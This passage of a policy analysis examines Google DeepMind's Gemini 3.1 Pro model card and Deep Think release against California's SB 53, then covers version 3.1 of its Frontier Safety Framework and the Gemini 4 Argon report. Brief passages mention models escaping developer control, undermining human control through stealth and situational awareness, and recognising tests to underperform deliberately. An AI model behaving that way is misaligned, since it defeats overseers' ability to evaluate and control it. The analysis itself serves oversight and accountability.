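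Google had decent grounds for leaving its methods out of the card, but these do not justify leaving out the results. It had built Gemini 3.1 Pro on a model it had already documented, was working under the same version of its framework, and had published 25 pages on its methods only three months before, so reprinting them would have told readers nothing new. However, the new model was different enough that Google evaluated it in full, and the older report could not contain the results of that evaluation. Lack of space does not explain the omission either, because Google fitted both of Gemini 3 Pro's cyber scores into a single table row in November.

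Google does not appear to have filled the gaps later, although it released the model as a preview and its model cards carry a notice that it may add updated evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Model cards*, an index with entries up to November 2026, still gives 19 February as the date of this card's last update. Its *Frontier safety* web page, which offers "the full results from our evaluations", listed only the Gemini 3 Pro report even after Google revised its framework in April.

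Google began to base other findings on the card. In July, Google DeepMind judged that Gemini 3.6 Flash was unlikely to reach any CCL, largely because Gemini 3.1 Pro had not reached one and the newer model was not materially more capable in the relevant domains, but it also ran additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.6 Flash. It refers readers to the Gemini 3.1 Pro card for more about the assessment, and that card refers them to the report on Gemini 3 Pro.

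## The documents under California's SB 53, and what Google published later in 2026

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, had been in force for six weeks when Google upgraded Deep Think. The law requires the largest AI developers to publish safety information when they release a model. The Gemini 3.1 Pro card leaves out several of the required items, and Deep Think subscribers had the upgrade for a week before the card appeared. Whether Google broke the law in either case depends partly on how much computation it used to train the model, which the card does not give.

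On 29 September 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom announced that he had signed SB 53 (Governor of California, 2025). He had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024 and then convened a working group to propose an alternative. A California Assembly committee analysis describes SB 53 as an attempt to carry out the group's recommendations and calls it a "very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency.

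### What the law requires

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces the text of the statute, which defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A company that trains such a model, or starts to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had gross revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, and Google's revenue is many times that amount.

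A large frontier developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework has to cover ten subjects, including how the company sets capability thresholds, uses outside evaluators, governs itself and decides when changes to a model are large enough to require new public disclosures. The company must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

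The company must also publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an existing one. The report contains basic facts about the model and summaries of the company's catastrophic risk assessments and their results. A model card can serve as the report. Developers may redact material to protect trade secrets or security, but under the codified text in Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, they must describe and justify what they removed and keep the full version for five years.

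The statute defines catastrophic risk more narrowly than Google's framework defines severe risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping the control of its developer or user, or carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight.

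Google's cyber CCL, by contrast, concerns help to human attackers, so the most notable finding in the February card falls partly outside the law's definition. The simulations of whole attacks that Google introduced in November come closer to what the legislature had in mind, because the model works alone. Harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the definition.

The law also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about compliance with their own frameworks. It exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable under the circumstances.

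Only California's attorney general can sue for these violations, so critics such as Nathan Calvin cannot bring a case themselves. The penalty depends on severity, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is just under 0.2 per cent of a year's revenue for a company just over the $500 million threshold, and a far smaller share for Google. Employees who work on the risk of serious safety incidents may report violations to the attorney general, and the law protects them from retaliation. They may know better than anyone outside Google when it ran its tests and how much computation it used.

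### Does Google's framework count?

Google does not appear to have published its own account of how it complies with SB 53. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill, wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for it. OpenAI also has a separate document, according to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI. The reviewer thought a separate document was unnecessary and tentatively welcomed Google's apparent decision not to write one.

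Even so, the Frontier Safety Framework is very probably Google's framework under SB 53. The statute requires "documented technical and organizational protocols" for managing catastrophic risk, and Google's document is a published set of protocols for severe risks. If Google is a large frontier developer and this is not its legal framework, it would have had to publish another, and none is apparent.

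A company with two documents might argue that its legal duty to comply covers only the one it wrote for the regulator. Google would find that harder to argue, so its promise to assess a new frontier model before the first external release is probably enforceable. However, the wording leaves a good deal to Google's judgement, which weakens the promise.

### The card, item by item

If Gemini 3.1 Pro is a frontier model under SB 53, the February card is the obvious candidate for its transparency report. The table compares the card with the statute's list of required contents.

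| Required item | What the card provides |
|---|---|
| Developer's website | Given, through links |
| A way to contact the developer | Absent |
| Release date | Month of publication only |
| Supported languages | Absent |
| Types of output | Given: text |
| Intended uses | Given: agentic tasks, advanced coding, long or multimodal inputs, algorithm development |
| Restrictions on use | By reference to the Gemini 3 Pro card, with links to terms of service |
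| Summary of risk assessments | Given briefly; methods by reference to the Gemini 3 Pro report |
| Results of the assessments | Given for all five domains, without a cyber score |
| Extent of outside evaluators' involvement | Absent |
| Other steps under the framework | A line on continued protections for CBRN and cyber; details by reference |

Some of these gaps are trivial. Anyone can find out how to contact Google, and the documentation linked from the card may well list the languages. An attorney general would have little reason to sue over either gap.

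The references to older documents are more debatable. The statute calls for a report "containing" the listed information, so on a strict reading a link is not enough. Google could reply that a link to a page on its own site gives readers the same information, and that the law already lets developers put the information inside a larger document. That seems a fair answer for the usage restrictions, since Google applies the same policy to both models, and for the test methods, to the extent that Google used the same ones.

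But the card cannot meet the requirement on outside evaluators by linking to another document. The Gemini 3 Pro report describes outside tests of an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, and does not identify who, if anyone, outside Google tested Gemini 3.1 Pro. If nobody did, Google could have met the requirement by writing "none". If the law applies to the model, this omission is the card's clearest shortfall.

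Google DeepMind's omission of the cyber score is probably lawful. SB 53 requires only "summaries" of assessments and results, and a court would probably accept the card's short entry on cyber. Zvi Mowshowitz and others had good reasons to want more detail, but the law's redaction rules would not help them much, because leaving out something a company never had to publish is not redaction.

### Seven days without results

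If SB 53 applied to the Deep Think update, Google had to publish a transparency report by 12 February. Google DeepMind's model card index has no separate card for Gemini 3 Deep Think, so the first document that could have met the requirement for a new model was the Gemini 3.1 Pro card of 19 February.

The release almost certainly counts as deployment. The statute defines deploying a frontier model as making it available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". It exempts access whose main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That exception might cover some of the researchers who got early access through the API, but it would not cover paying subscribers who used Deep Think in the Gemini app.

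It is harder to say whether the model was new or substantially modified. The statute leaves much of this to developers, since each has to explain in its own framework how it decides. The definition of a frontier model concerns training, which helps Google. If Google had only let Gemini 3 Pro think for longer, or combined answers from many copies of it, it could argue that it had not modified the model and that the November documents still covered it. A large jump in scores would then be evidence of a better product built on the same model.

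That defence fails if the update ran on Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Google's launch post suggests. Google described Gemini 3.1 Pro as a new model, gave it its own card and fully evaluated it, so it could hardly argue that the same model was an unmodified Gemini 3 Pro a week earlier. The defence would have the same problem if the update ran on an early version of Gemini 3.1, unless that version was much closer to Gemini 3 Pro than the scores imply.

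The largest uncertainty is the training compute. Outsiders can estimate it from a developer's hardware, the likely length of training or a model's performance, but these estimates can be badly wrong. Strong performance does not prove that a model exceeds the threshold, because better methods can produce the same ability with less computation. The computation Deep Think uses to answer questions does not count towards the total.

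The count includes later training. To use invented figures, if Google had used 8 × 10^25 operations for Gemini 3 Pro and another 3 × 10^25 to turn it into Gemini 3.1 Pro, the total would be 1.1 × 10^26, which would make the newer model a frontier model even though the older one was not. If the true total was below 10^26, the law required no transparency report for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and neither the week's delay nor the gaps in the card broke it. California's Department of Technology has until 1 January 2027 to recommend whether to change the definition so that it still covers models at the frontier.

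The case for a breach is therefore strong on deployment and fairly strong on whether the model was new, but it is unproven whether Gemini 3.1 Pro was above the compute threshold. If it was, Google probably published a week late. The penalty would probably be small, because the delay was short and the eventual results put the model below every CCL.

According to Mowshowitz, Google replied to its critics that the upgrade triggered no requirement under its framework. If Google had released a new frontier model, that statement looks wrong, and the law covers misleading statements about compliance. But Mowshowitz was paraphrasing, and Google could argue that it had reasonably judged that the gains did not materially affect severe risk. Whether Google also breached its duty to follow the framework depends on whether it finished testing before 12 February, and the card does not date the tests.

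### Version 3.1 of the framework

Google DeepMind published version 3.1 of its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 April 2026, so it did not govern either February release. The main addition is the tracked capability level (TCL), which marks abilities that could lead to "significant" harm, rather than the "severe" harm that defines a CCL. If a model reaches a TCL, Google has to assess the remaining risk and apply proportionate protections, but it does not need a safety case. An alert threshold, by contrast, only warns that a model may be near a CCL.

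Of the two TCLs, the CBRN one covers help to actors with low to medium resources that creates a material risk of attacks causing significant but not severe harm. The GovAI reviewer objected that Google does not explain where significant harm ends and severe harm begins. Even so, the new level exposes a limit of the February card, because a finding that Gemini 3.1 Pro fell short of the CBRN CCL does not show whether the model could have contributed to a smaller attack.

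The other TCL concerns stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches it if, without further protections, Google "cannot rule out the model significantly undermining human control". This threshold closely resembles the exploratory misalignment CCLs in version 3.0, so Google has in effect moved a similar danger from the critical tier to a lower one. It has also made the consequences more concrete, because a model at this level now requires periodic risk assessments that cover high-risk uses inside the company. The change matters in practice because Gemini 3.1 Pro scored nearly perfectly on three tests of situational awareness.

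SB 53 requires a justification for material changes. The new version of the framework ends with a list of changes, and Flynn and colleagues added a short note to their September 2025 post saying that TCLs would help the company spot "potential less extreme risks sooner". Neither the list nor the note explains the change for misalignment, though the framework describes the new TCL as a baseline above which such risks may begin to appear.

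Some of the new text matches the statute closely. Google now explains how it decides whether it has made a "substantial modification" that calls for a new assessment. The earlier test was whether a model had new capabilities or materially better performance. Google must now also believe that the increase could materially undermine its case that the risks are acceptable, which makes the decision depend heavily on the company's own judgment. The question will come up often, since Google DeepMind's index lists cards for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 3.7 Flash and 3.8 Flash dated 21 July, 13 August and 2 September.

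The statute requires a developer to explain how it decides when a modified model needs new public disclosures, but Google explains only when such a model needs new tests. Google still does not promise to publish test results when it releases a model, so something like the Deep Think episode could happen again under these rules. The clearest duty to publish on time would come from California law.

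The new governance section is three sentences long. In it, Google DeepMind states that it has clearly allocated responsibilities and that legal, compliance and safety reviews include escalation procedures. As the GovAI reviewer pointed out, the section does not identify who makes which decisions, who can block a release or what happens when internal teams disagree. It may satisfy the law's requirement to describe internal governance, but it would not help an outsider determine who approved Deep Think's release without results.

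In the glossary, Google DeepMind now describes alert thresholds as set "marginally earlier" than CCLs, whereas its 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 placed them "significantly below". If the newer wording is accurate, a model that has reached the cyber alert threshold may be closer to the CCL than readers of the older report would have thought. Version 3.1 also allows Google to change an alert threshold that a model has reached, if the model is still far from the CCL. That is sensible when the original threshold was too cautious, but outsiders cannot check whether it was.

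### Gemini 4 Argon

Google followed a different release plan for its next major model, Gemini 4 Argon. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 1 October that the company first gave the model to selected cyber defenders through its Fairwind Program. Google said the model had found a critical vulnerability in software used by hospitals worldwide.

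The safety post, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), came twelve days later. The model card index also gives 13 October for Argon, but it shows only the latest update, so Google may have published an earlier version of the card at launch. If it did not, the timing raises the February question again. Version 3.1 of the framework lets Google skip a full assessment for small, low-risk releases to trusted testers, subject to internal approval. SB 53 has no exception for small releases as such, and defenders who use a model to find flaws in real software are doing more than evaluating it.

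Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) runs to more than 90 pages, about ten times the length of the Gemini 3.1 Pro card. It has a general section on independent external safety testing and separate ones for CBRN, cyber and manipulation. The CBRN chapter also has a section on whether the model recognises tests and deliberately underperforms. The February card covered neither external testing nor test recognition and deliberate underperformance.

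Google assessed Argon against TCLs as well as CCLs, and included sections on how well its protections against cyber and CBRN misuse withstand jailbreaks. For machine learning research, where Gemini 3.1 Pro had saturated one of the main benchmarks, Google considered AI's effect on research as a whole as well as test scores. It found no significant end-to-end acceleration, but reported that AI was automating some parts of the work while humans remained involved.

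Cyber has its own seven-page chapter, with threat models, a CCL assessment and outside testing. The February card covered it in part of a table row. Argon's restricted launch shows that Google saw both value and danger in the model's cyber skills. The restriction doesn't mean Argon reached the cyber CCL, because Google also applies protections to models below that level.
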